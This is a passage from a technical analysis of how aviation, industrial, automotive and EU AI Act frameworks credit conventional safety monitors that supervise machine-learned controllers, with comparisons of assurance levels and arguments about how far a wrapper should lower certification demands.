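This is essentially the Simplex architecture with a separate component for checking inputs, which is useful because a faulty sensor can cause an otherwise correct monitor to fail. Designers develop the protective elements to the assurance level that the hazard requires and can develop the complex function to a lower one. They still have to work out the limits and the recoverable set for their own aircraft. The standard is voluntary, but a regulator can accept it as a way of meeting a legal requirement.

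### The credit EASA gives to monitors and backups

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning in March 2024. EASA describes the contents as usable objectives but not yet definitive guidance. It may still refer to them in individual certification projects, so applicants can't safely ignore them.

Civil aviation gives each function a development assurance level, from A, where an error could be catastrophic, to E, where an error has no effect on safety. Initially, EASA will not accept learned components that contain items at level A or B, because it has little operating experience and lacks ways to demonstrate some of the hardest objectives. It also does not allow the assurance level to be reduced for items inside a learned component.

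Conventional practice is more permissive. Under ARP4754, the aviation standard that EASA cites for assigning levels, designers can develop one function to level A and another to a level as low as C if the two are independent and a catastrophic failure would require errors in both. They could therefore pair a conventional monitor at level A with a learned flight controller at level C, the highest level EASA accepts for one.

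Whether EASA would allow this depends on how it applies the ban on reductions. If the ban covers only the division of work inside the learned component, an outside monitor can still lower the level of the whole component from A to C. If it covers every reduction, the policy needs level A and EASA won't accept it. The first reading fits the text better, since EASA has designers assign levels down to the learned component and then forbids reductions for items within it. But the project is possible only under that reading, so an applicant should settle the question with EASA before starting the design.

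EASA gives explicit credit to monitors and backups under the heading "AI safety risk mitigation". Its example is real-time monitoring of the learned component's output, with "recovery through a traditional backup system". This protection can compensate for gaps in *learning assurance* (the evidence that the data, training and finished model are adequate) and in *explainability* (the information that engineers and users need to understand the model's outputs).

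If a team can show that its flight controller meets its performance targets but can't explain why the network outputs one elevator command rather than another, a monitor and a backup could make up for part of the missing explanation. The team would still have to analyse how the controller might fail, protect the training data against tampering and carry out the ethics assessment, because EASA excludes these areas from the credit it gives for a monitor and backup.

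EASA does not quantify the credit, so a team can't calculate in advance how much learning assurance a given monitor will replace. The protection must be proportionate to the remaining risk, and it is more likely to be needed when the function is critical, the AI has more authority or there is little service experience. The safety assessment also covers the protection, which may lead to requirements that it be independent of the learned component.

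EASA's example of how to derive failure probabilities is more quantitative. Engineers estimate how often the model fails, add a margin for conditions absent from its test data, and then analyse how any later processing changes the result. A filter that corrects commands could count as such processing, and engineers would then use its miss rate to reduce the calculated failure rate. However, EASA warns that errors estimated this way are averages and acknowledges that linking them to the probabilities in a safety analysis is still difficult.

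Some monitoring earns no credit because EASA expects it anyway. Each learned component has an *operational design domain*, the range of conditions it was designed for. EASA expects a way to detect inputs from outside this range and a function that keeps the aircraft safe when they occur. It lists sensor failure as one cause of such inputs. Much of FDIR would therefore belong to the ordinary safety case of a learned flight controller, regardless of what it might replace.

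### When no pilot can intervene

EASA classifies AI systems by how much authority a person keeps over them. At Level 1 the system only assists. At Level 2 it can decide and act, but the user must be able to intervene in every action. At Level 3 either the user can override the system only in limited cases, after an alert, or no user is involved.

The X-62A carries a safety pilot who can take control from its learned policy, so a civil version might qualify for Level 2. If designers replaced the pilot with an automatic backup, the aircraft would move to Level 3, however good the backup was, because a software monitor doesn't count as the user. Issue 02 covers only Levels 1 and 2, and its detailed objectives address supervised and unsupervised learning. An uncrewed aircraft flown by a reinforcement-learned policy is therefore outside its scope because of both its level and its learning method.

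Proposed Issue 03 addresses both gaps. In it, EASA (2026) added reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3 automation, and invited comments until 12 August 2026. A paper EASA (2026) presented to Asian and Pacific aviation authorities in September still lists Issue 03 as proposed.

A personal blog, mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), describes the opening chapters of the draft. It reports two ideas that could matter for supervised policies. One is delegated oversight, in which an independent system watches in place of an absent human. This is close to a monitor's role, although EASA's purpose is to meet the AI Act's human oversight requirement.

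The other idea is a *net safety benefit*. According to mefby, an AI system that demonstrably makes operations safer could have its assurance level reduced by one, but never for the most catastrophic failure conditions and never below a fixed minimum. An EASA board would judge each case. This credit is for improving safety rather than for containing the AI, so a learned collision-avoidance system that saved aircraft might qualify even without a wrapper, while a well-contained policy that only saved fuel might not.

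Binding rules are further off. *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (AIN, 2025) reports that in November 2025 EASA began consulting on Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, its first regulatory proposal on AI. The notice includes specifications for data-driven systems that assist people or work in teams with them. It is a general framework for all of aviation, and EASA told Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that a second proposal will connect it to the existing rules for each sector. In September 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) described the agency as still moving towards requirements for individual domains.

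In parallel, an industry group run jointly by SAE and EUROCAE, which publish many of the technical standards used in aircraft certification, is writing a standard process for developing and approving machine-learning products (SAE ARP6983, EUROCAE ED-324). EASA plans to draw on it when it completes its own list of acceptable methods. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* lists the group among the agency's partners, and EASA's September 2026 paper mentions no finished standard. The group has concentrated on supervised learning with training completed before use, so the first edition would probably give little direct help with a policy trained by reinforcement learning.

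### Factories and road vehicles

Industrial safety has long relied on a separate safety system instead of assuring the ordinary controller. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, distinguishes a plant's control system from the safety system that intervenes when control fails. A learned policy can be part of the control system, and its designers don't have to develop it to a *safety integrity level* (SIL 1 to SIL 4) as long as the safety system is independent of it.

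Under the 2010 edition, such a controller can't be assumed to fail dangerously less often than once in 100,000 hours, and any assumed rate must be supported by data. Showing a rate of 10⁻⁵ an hour with 95% confidence takes 300,000 hours without a dangerous command, or about 34 years on one machine.

The policy's quality still affects which SIL the safety system needs. Suppose a plant may have one accident in ten million hours. If the policy issues dangerous commands at the lowest rate its designers may claim, about one every 11 years, the safety system may fail on one demand in 100, which corresponds to SIL 2. If the policy issues one every 1,000 hours, the safety system has to act nearly nine times a year. At that frequency, the standard uses the safety system's own failure rate, which must stay below 10⁻⁷ per hour, so the system needs SIL 3. The better policy lowers the required level by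 one, but only if the team can produce data to support the claimed rate.

IEC 61508 is much more restrictive about learning inside the safety system. Its tables of software techniques list AI-based fault correction and dynamic reconfiguration as not recommended for SIL 2 and above, though designers may still use them if they justify the choice. The rule predates modern neural networks, but it supports the same division of work as ECSS's advice against mitigating machine learning with more machine learning.

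ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) is a technical report on functional safety and AI. It classifies applications by the AI's role and by how well existing safety methods can cover it. One category covers AI outside the safety function that can still affect it indirectly. A learned policy supervised by a conventional monitor seems to belong there, because a worse policy triggers the monitor more often. Technical reports don't set requirements, so ISO and IEC began work on TS 22440, a specification that would set them.

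Carmakers use ISO 26262, which grades safety requirements from ASIL A to ASIL D, the strictest. Below these is QM, which requires ordinary quality management but no special safety process. Designers may divide a requirement between two independent elements. For example, they may divide an ASIL D requirement by assigning D to a safety mechanism and QM to the function it supervises. In principle, a learned driving controller supervised this way could be developed under QM instead of ASIL D.

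The independence condition is hard to meet in practice. An emergency brake that uses the same camera and learned object detector as the driving controller would not meet it. Even with separate sensors, the brake would have to recognise every relevant obstacle at ASIL D, which may be as hard as the problem the brake was meant to simplify. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) adapts the automotive standards to AI components. It is a publicly available specification, a preliminary kind of ISO document. Manufacturers apply it voluntarily or because a customer requires it.

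### The EU AI Act

The AI Act of 2024 defines a *safety component* as one that performs a safety function, or whose failure endangers people or property. A learned monitor meets this definition. A learned flight controller probably does too, since its failure endangers people whenever the monitor doesn't work. The definition contains no exception for supervised components, though a designer might argue that a good enough wrapper removes the danger.

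The answer may differ for water, gas, heating and electricity supply. An explanatory passage in the Act describes the safety components of such infrastructure as systems that protect it directly but are not necessary for it to function. By that description, a learned alarm for excessive water pressure would be a safety component, but a learned pump controller might not be. The heavier duties would then apply to the protective system, much as they do under IEC 61508.

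The EU AI Act sets requirements for high-risk systems on risk management, data, human oversight and robustness. Backup and fail-safe plans are one way to achieve robustness under the Act, but a system that has them must still meet the other requirements in full.

These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 for the listed high-risk uses, which include critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2027 for AI in products already subject to EU safety law. An amending law moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

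The Act's high-risk duties don't apply directly to aircraft and cars. Instead, EU institutions have to take the requirements into account when they write the rules for each sector, which is why EASA made its 2025 proposal. The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* (2026), adds this instruction to further articles of sector legislation. How much credit a wrapper gets in an aircraft will therefore depend more on EASA's rules than on the Act.

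### How far the wrapper lowers the demand

The frameworks give very different answers for a policy whose failure could kill people, even when an independent conventional system supervises it.

| Framework | Assurance the policy still needs | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| ECSS criticality categories | one category lower, from A to B | software in the wrapper stays at category A |
| ARP4754, without AI guidance | up to two levels lower, from A to C | the wrapper is at level A and independent |
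| ASTM F3269 | lower than the hazard would otherwise require | the protective elements carry the assurance |
| EASA Issue 02 | incomplete learning assurance and explainability allowed | no item in the learned component at level A or B |
| IEC 61508 | none as a safety system | no claim better than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures an hour |
| ISO 26262 | as low as QM | the safety mechanism meets ASIL D independently |
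| EU AI Act | no stated reduction | not applicable |

The levels aren't equivalent across industries, so a two-level drop in aviation can't be compared directly with a four-level drop in a car. The larger reductions come from standards written for conventional systems. A conventional controller can have design errors too, but engineers usually know what its commands are meant to achieve and can test it against explicit requirements. Allowing the same reduction for a learned policy assumes the wrapper will be equally able to handle commands that nobody designed.

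### Should the wrapper earn credit?

The best argument for giving a wrapper certification credit is that a correct wrapper enforces its limits whatever the policy does. More evidence about the training data wouldn't make it enforce a torque limit more reliably. If certifiers still demand that evidence, a small company has to pay for both the wrapper and a full assurance programme, and may decide that a conventional controller is cheaper. It would also have to repeat much of the work after each retraining, even though the limits hadn't changed.

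In its September 2026 paper, EASA applies similar reasoning to AI-based tools that organisations use in their own work, proposing that a tool may need no qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. A monitor also checks output independently, but it doesn't verify it fully, because it checks only whether a command respects the limits and not whether the command is a good one.

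This is also the main argument against large reductions. Suppose 1% of a policy's dangerous commands involve a hazard the monitor doesn't cover, such as shaking an antenna at its natural frequency. If weaker assurance lets the rate of dangerous commands rise from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻³ an hour, accidents from that hazard rise from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁵ an hour, even if the monitor catches every other dangerous command. Any common cause that defeats both the policy and the monitor has the same effect.

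Designers can also take credit for the same monitor twice. A team might use it to lower the policy from level A to level C, and then again to excuse gaps in the learning assurance that level C requires. Each step could look reasonable to a reviewer who saw only that step. This can happen because EASA treats the choice of level and the gaps in learning assurance as separate questions, so a safety case should list every place where it relies on the monitor.

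A drop of one or two levels with a firm minimum, as in ECSS and ARP4754, is easier to defend for a learned controller than a drop to QM. It gives credit for the wrapper but still requires evidence about how often the policy issues dangerous commands with enforcement off. A larger drop could be justified where physics limits what the policy can do. If a heater's power supply can't deliver enough current to damage anything, there is little reason to examine how the network that controls it was trained. A flight controller can cause harm in many more ways, and a list of limits may miss some of them.
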